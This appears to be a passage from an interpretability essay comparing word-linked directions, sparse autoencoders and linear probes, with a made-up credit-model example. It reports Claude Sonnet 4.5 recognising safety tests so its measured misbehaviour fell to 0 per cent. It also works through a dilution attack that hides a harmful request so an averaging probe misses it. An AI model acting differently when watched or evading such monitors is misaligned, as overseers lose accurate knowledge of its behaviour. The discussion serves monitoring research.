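Word-linked directions carry meaningful content only from a little over a third of the way through the network until shortly before the output. In those layers, about 25 are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. Excluding entries that mainly produce the next word, at most about 15 per cent of the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary line up with these directions. Many of the other entries track details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

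Variance measures how much the activations change, not how much they contribute to the computation, so these figures don't mean that 90 per cent of the computation takes place elsewhere. The experiments with split vectors showed that a small share of the variance can matter a great deal. Interventions are a better guide to which tasks depend on the words.

In one experiment, the model read a passage with lines of similar length. When it continued the passage, it broke the line in roughly the right place, but no number words were among the top-scoring words. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, number words did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had information about the length both times, but the word-linked directions mattered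 only when it had to state the number or use it for an unusual purpose.

The same happened with a Spanish passage. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's example of a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest word-linked directions at each point in the text, except those linked to words the model was about to produce. When they did this over a wide enough range of layers, the model got almost none of the two-step questions right. But it did about as well as before at judging whether a text was positive or negative, recognising grammatical sentences, and answering multiple-choice questions.

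The lens can only return words, so finding them is no surprise. The discovery is that the model uses some of these directions in its reasoning when it isn't about to output the words. But a direction that makes "spider" more likely need not stand for exactly what people mean by a spider. A familiar word can also have an unexpected role in a model, as when Gemma uses "lack" to shorten its answers.

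Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a language model may favour word-linked directions because it can act only by producing words. They predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual counterpart. If this explanation is right, the overlap with human vocabulary exists largely because language models are built to produce words, so we can't assume that a chess program or a protein model would have anything similar.

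The lens may also show only part of a word that the vocabulary splits into pieces, such as "black" for "blackmail". The researchers built a second version for about 12,700 common words. It can read whole words such as "blackmail", but it sometimes shows the answer without the steps before it. The researchers also could not make sense of some of the original lens's results. The code is public, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a small example on an open model, but the main results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

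### Terms for partial agreement

If networks share only some human concepts, or use them only for some tasks, researchers have to check whether a human word fits each computation. The word "Spanish" scores highly in the lens both when Claude picks a Spanish author and when it keeps writing in Spanish, but it is a good term for explaining the first and a poor one for the second.

A model can also represent information when the matching word is missing. In another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, a sentence in the past tense strongly affected a probe for tense that ignored the word-linked directions, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. The model had represented the tense, but not in the form it uses to answer questions. The researchers therefore don't claim that monitoring only the word-linked directions would reveal every harmful plan, since a habit that training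 had reinforced often enough might bypass those directions.

Partial agreement may also make a model harder to edit. If a human concept corresponds to six or more dictionary entries, as most HowNet units did, changing one entry may alter only part of the concept. Hu and colleagues suggest that this could explain why edits to a model's knowledge are often incomplete or have side effects.

A realist can say that the network's own terms include some human concepts and many others, and that experiments will show which terms are human concepts. Williams and colleagues could accept this and still doubt that all those terms belong to one complete explanation.

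Future models' concepts may match people's more or less closely than those of today's models do, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the word-linked directions change with a model's size. Researchers could apply the lens to increasingly capable models to see whether human words explain more or less of their reasoning. An increase would support Huh and colleagues' hypothesis only if it also appeared in networks that don't learn from human language, and studying those networks would require a different lens.

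## Detecting harmful requests, and how purpose selects the terms

Companies that offer language models want to know when a user asks for help with something harmful. "Harmful request" is a human concept, and a model may have no single component that matches it. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of two ways to detect such requests, one starting from the human concept and the other from the components that sparse autoencoders find.

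### Probes against dictionary entries

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who ran the comparison, had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders without knowing how good they were, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check them against. They reasoned that if the autoencoders had captured the model's concepts, they should help with some practical task. They chose to test this by detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's chat models.

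The researchers expected the dictionaries to have an advantage on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can use every activation in a layer, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples it is trained on. A detector that uses only a few dictionary entries is less able to do this.

For training, the researchers took harmful requests from one public collection and ordinary instructions from another. They wrapped some of the harmful requests in jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They made others harmless by changing the task, for example to counting the words in the request. The unfamiliar data came from other collections, including one of prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks. Harmful requests kept that label even if a jailbreak made the model comply.

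The researchers scored the detectors by AUC, which measures how reliably harmful requests get higher scores than harmless ones. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Detectors that used a single entry from an autoencoder's dictionary couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 entries, they did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

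Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on its reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, performance fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts but by only 0.002 on new prompts of a familiar kind, so testing only on familiar kinds of prompts would hardly have revealed the loss.

The dictionaries also helped the researchers find a flaw in their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best entries for telling the two collections apart seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. This probably helped the linear probe too, since it would otherwise have learned those differences.

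In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result on a wider range of tasks. Dictionary entries sometimes outperformed simpler methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find accidental differences in the data without an autoencoder, for instance by looking at the texts that scored highest on a linear probe.

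### Whose concept of harm?

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for the result. The autoencoder might have missed or distorted the concepts that matter. It might have captured them well but captured the accidental patterns equally well, so that limiting a detector to a few entries would not favor the right ones. Or "harmful" might not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, partly because it depends on the values of the people who write the labels. Only the first explanation would mean that the autoencoder failed to find the model's own concepts.

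The researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect dictionary might not have performed best. He thought the experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few sensible concepts, not whether the dictionary contains the model's concepts.

Another commenter in the discussion with Marks imagined a model that uses its own concept, "schmarmful", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful as the benchmark defines it. A dictionary that included "schmarmful" would have the right component but still score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. The commenter suggested using the dictionary's entries to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it.

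That would be a fairer test of whether the entries belong to the model, and it might well reverse the ranking. A company that wants to block harmful requests needs a detector for harm as people understand it, but predicting when the model will refuse requires a detector for harm as the model represents it.

### A change of direction

After the comparison, the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It had other reasons too, including feature absorption and disappointing results elsewhere on removing knowledge from models. In late 2025 it went further. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal and would now judge its methods by how well they solved specific tasks. Neel Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, argued for tasks that connect to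 concrete safety goals. (Nanda was also the first author of the study of modular addition, one of the best-known successes of reverse engineering.)

The team's main example is a test that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in safety tests had dropped to 0 per cent because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The result did not require a full account of the model, though Google DeepMind warns that side effects of the intervention are hard to rule out in such experiments.

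The team still recommends autoencoders for finding things that nobody knew to look for. When people can already specify a concept, it recommends collecting examples of it and starting with the simplest method.

### Do the results of 2025 hold up?

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google now monitors some uses of Gemini with probes informed by their findings. Their best probes did about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each prompt, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

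But the probes did not generalise as easily as the earlier comparison suggested. Those trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. A simple linear probe gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a score and averages the scores, which can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose that 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. If someone hides the request among 980 harmless tokens that score −1 each, the average becomes

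(20 × 5 − 980 × 1)/1000 = −0.88

and the probe misses it. One of the new designs takes the highest scores instead of averaging. This helped with long prompts, but none of the new techniques significantly reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

Probes may also detect whether a request sounds harmful rather than whether it is. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on pairs of prompts with the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" On prompts of this type, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a text-only classifier. On prompts from other collections, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the requests that sounded harmful but weren't. Tsatsos also cites Wang and colleagues,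 whose probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions, and did no better than counting words.

Smith and colleagues also tested their probe on prompts that only sound harmful. Their results may differ because their training data were larger and included disguised and defused requests, which could have made the probe rely less on wording. Another possible reason is that AUC measures only the order of the scores. A probe can rank nearly every harmful request above nearly every harmless one and still raise many false alarms if its cut-off is too low.

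*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a more basic reason for caution. If a model represents more properties than it has dimensions, a linear probe can work on every combination of properties in its training data and fail on new ones. In the earlier example of five properties in two dimensions, a probe that measures along direction 1 gets 1 when only property 1 is present and at most 0.31 when only one of the others is, so a cut-off of 0.5 makes no mistakes on single properties. But when properties 1 and 3 occur together, the measurement is 0.19 and the probe misses property 1. When 2 and 5 occur together, it is 0.62 and the probe wrongly detects property 1.

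*Stop Probing, Start Coding* finds that sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations too, but it recommends better sparse coding methods instead of a return to probes. The poor results in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial tests also leave a lot of room for improvement. So the dictionaries of 2025 did worse than the probe for reasons that researchers may be able to fix. No result from 2026 shows dictionaries outperforming the probe, but the probe's near-perfect score now seems to have depended heavily on the data.

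### The case for letting purpose decide

Pluralists can explain why different sets of terms might be right for different jobs. Williams and colleagues reject the idea of a "One True Decomposition". In their view, feature splitting looks like a defect in autoencoders only if there is one correct level of detail to find. If there isn't, a small dictionary and a large one may suit different questions.

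Their explanatory pluralism, for which they cite the philosopher Sandra Mitchell, holds that scientific understanding often requires several models that describe a subject in different, overlapping ways and serve different aims. In Mitchell's work on social insects, for example, genetic differences between workers can explain how a colony divides its labour, and so can simple rules that each worker follows in response to its surroundings. Each model leaves out causes that the other includes, and explaining a particular colony may require both. Biologists don't have to choose one model as the only true account, though either can be wrong about the insects.

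Even Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on its reader's concepts and aims. For harmful requests, values also determine what counts as a correct answer. Tsatsos describes the labels in the main dataset as statements of what a well-calibrated model should refuse. Two groups who disagree about whether a model should discuss how to pick a lock will label the examples differently and get different probes, even from the same activations.

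Other philosophers have argued that an explanation can contain falsehoods and still give understanding. Catherine Elgin's standard example is the ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. Real gases differ from this, but the model still shows how pressure depends on temperature and volume because the differences hardly matter under ordinary conditions. Henk de Regt connects understanding to skill. He argues that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation, so the same theory may be intelligible to one group and not to another.

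Will Fleisher has applied this kind of argument to AI. Critics such as Cynthia Rudin object that a simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, or it would be as complicated as the model itself. Fleisher answers that scientists accept simplified models all the time, and that a simplified explanation of an AI system can work the same way if it keeps what matters for the question.

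### One credit model, four explanations

A made-up credit model shows how the terms can change with the question. A bank's network has two hidden neurons, x and y. Income and debt payments are in thousands of euros a month, and r is the ReLU:

x = r(income − 2 × debt payments)

y = r(missed payments + 2 − years at current address)

score = x − y

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 1. Here are two applicants:

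| Applicant | Income | Debt payments | Missed payments | Years at address | x | y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| David | 2.4 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

The bank lends to David, who has missed five payments, and rejects Clara, who has never missed one.

Clara, the loan applicant, wants to know why the bank rejected her and what she could have done about it. She needs an explanation that uses terms from her own application, such as income and debt. With €600 more income a month, or €300 less in debt payments, she would have scored 1 and got the loan. This explanation fails if the change wouldn't have altered the decision, or if Clara can't understand it.

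European law now gives people in her position a right to something similar. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit company told the customer that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

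The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR* (Palazzo, 2025) describes this as the Court's first judgment to recognise a right to explanation under the EU's data protection law. For a bigger network than the one in our example, sending Clara all the equations would therefore not meet the requirement, even though they describe the calculation completely.

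Suppose the bank discovers that people who have recently moved usually repay their loans, and asks an engineer to stop the network from rejecting so many of them. She needs to know which component causes the error and what else it does. If she has labelled neuron y "missed payments", she might set the weight on missed payments to zero. Clara's y would still be 1, so the bank would still reject her. Removing neuron y would get Clara her loan, but missed payments would no longer count against anyone.

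The engineer gets what she wants by removing the part of y that depends on the address, so that y = r(missed payments). Clara then scores 1.4, and an applicant with three missed payments still loses three points. An explanation is inadequate for the engineer's purpose if it predicts the wrong effect for a change or leaves out a side effect.

Marks thinks that interpretability may be most useful for a harder version of this problem, when no data separate the unwanted cue from the intended one. His team tried this on a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. Once the team had found the classifier's features linked to gender, it could remove them without labelled examples of gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had looked.

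An auditor who checks the original network for faults doesn't know in advance what they look like. If he tests familiar concepts one at a time on people like Clara, the network seems sensible, because each missed payment lowers the score by 1 and living at the same address for longer raises it. He would miss that for someone who has lived in one place for seven years, the first five missed payments don't lower the score, which is why David got his loan. The auditor needs a complete list of the network's components and how their inputs interact, including components that have no familiar name, because an explanation that omits something important fails even if the rest is accurate.

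He may also have a right to see more than Clara can. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, the Court of Justice requires the company to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

An economist might study the network to learn why people fail to repay loans. She needs terms that apply to borrowers beyond this bank. Neuron x may be a good start because it roughly measures how much income people have left after their debts. Neuron y may reflect the bank's files more than its borrowers. If the bank often lacks a new resident's earlier payment history, a short time at one address could be a sign of missing records. If the pattern then disappeared in another bank's data, the explanation would not help her, even if it described this network perfectly. Buckner's distinction between real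 patterns and artefacts is more useful to her than to Clara.

### Three objections from the realist

A realist can accept that these people ask different questions and still deny that purpose should determine the terms. The realist may worry that an explanation can satisfy its reader and still be false. According to the Austrian court, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment actually used had led to her rejection. Even an explanation in simple terms would have misled her if it had explained the wrong score. The Court of Justice held that the company had to explain how the actual result was produced and why it differed from the one she had received.

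People who rely on familiar terms can also miss faults they didn't expect. Nobody would find David's case by checking a list of suspicious concepts, since it is reasonable for a bank to consider missed payments and time at an address. Similarly, a probe for harmful requests can find only the kinds of harm that people thought to label. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the related complaint that if research projects survive only when they beat simpler methods on some measure of performance, researchers will keep whatever improves the measure, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

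Google DeepMind's partial answer is that researchers can choose tasks that test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal had to discover it. This tests whether a method can find something its users weren't told to look for. But somebody chose the hidden goal, so success is weaker evidence that the method would find a fault nobody had imagined.

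The realist's best objection is that interventions can fail when a term doesn't match what the network computes, as the engineer's first repair did. In the discussion with Marks, a commenter who had tested many directions in language models reported the same problem with linear probes. The probes classified well, but changing the activations along their directions didn't control the models. Directions found by subtracting one group's average activations from another's worked much better. This is only an informal report, and researchers have steered Othello-GPT with directions from linear probes. Still, it fits what we know about probes, which can classify well by using information that is merely correlated with the cause.

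Tsatsos found something similar when he reused probes on later versions of a model. Further training had turned the direction between the average harmless and the average harmful prompt by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes classified almost as well as before. A term can therefore be good enough for detection even if its direction differs somewhat from the current direction between the two averages. Changing the model's behaviour might require a more accurate direction.

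### Does the pluralist's reply concede the point?

Williams and colleagues can reply that none of this counts against them, because a false explanation of Clara's rejection doesn't help anyone understand, predict or change what the network does, and so fails their own test. On this view, a purpose can justify choosing one faithful explanation over another, but not choosing an unfaithful one.

What anyone wants from an explanation doesn't affect whether another €600 a month would have got Clara her loan, or what changing neuron y would do. Under the judgment in the Austrian case, the customer's needs likewise determine the form of the explanation, but the explanation has to describe what the company actually did. A pluralist who accepts this concedes to the realist that the network determines which answers are right.

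Ayonrinde and Jaburi could ask for more. All four people use facts that follow from the same three equations, or add facts about the world outside the network, such as which debts Clara can pay off. For this network, their explanations therefore seem best described as extracts from one full explanation, each chosen for a different reader.

But the full explanation is readable here only because the network has two neurons. Any readable account of a language model has to leave things out, and several short accounts can fit equally well while dividing the computation differently, as happened with the tiny logic networks. The pluralist concedes that each of these accounts can fail, but not that one of them must be the correct decomposition.

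Idealisation causes trouble for the reply itself. Suppose the bank gives Clara this simpler formula:

score = income − 2 × debt payments − missed payments + years at address − 2

The formula leaves out the ReLUs, so it isn't faithful to the network. For Clara's application it gives exactly the right score, 0.4, and correctly predicts the effect of a higher income or smaller debts. But if she stays at her address until the fifth year, it predicts a score of 4.4, while the network would give her only 1.4. The formula also implies that each of David's missed payments lowered his score by a point, though none of them did. So it is a good idealisation for Clara's question, but dangerous for the auditor to rely on.

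So purpose determines which errors an explanation may contain, as well as which faithful explanation to choose. A pluralist who follows Elgin or Fleisher should say this openly, since otherwise the reply rules out the idealisations they want to keep. The realist can answer that the size of each error is still a fact about the network, and that we can't know which errors are harmless without comparing the explanation with a more accurate one.

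That is true only for some purposes. The bank can check Clara's explanation by running the network again with a higher income, without knowing anything about its neurons. The engineer can test her repair on past applications, but she needs to find the right component first. The auditor has a harder task, because he can't test the network on every possible applicant and doesn't know which ones would reveal a fault.

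A company can test a probe for harmful requests on thousands of labelled examples and use it with some confidence on similar requests, even if the model has no concept of harm that matches the labels. But the company has no examples of a jailbreak that nobody has tried, so it would need to know what the probe responds to and whether an attacker could change that while keeping the request harmful.
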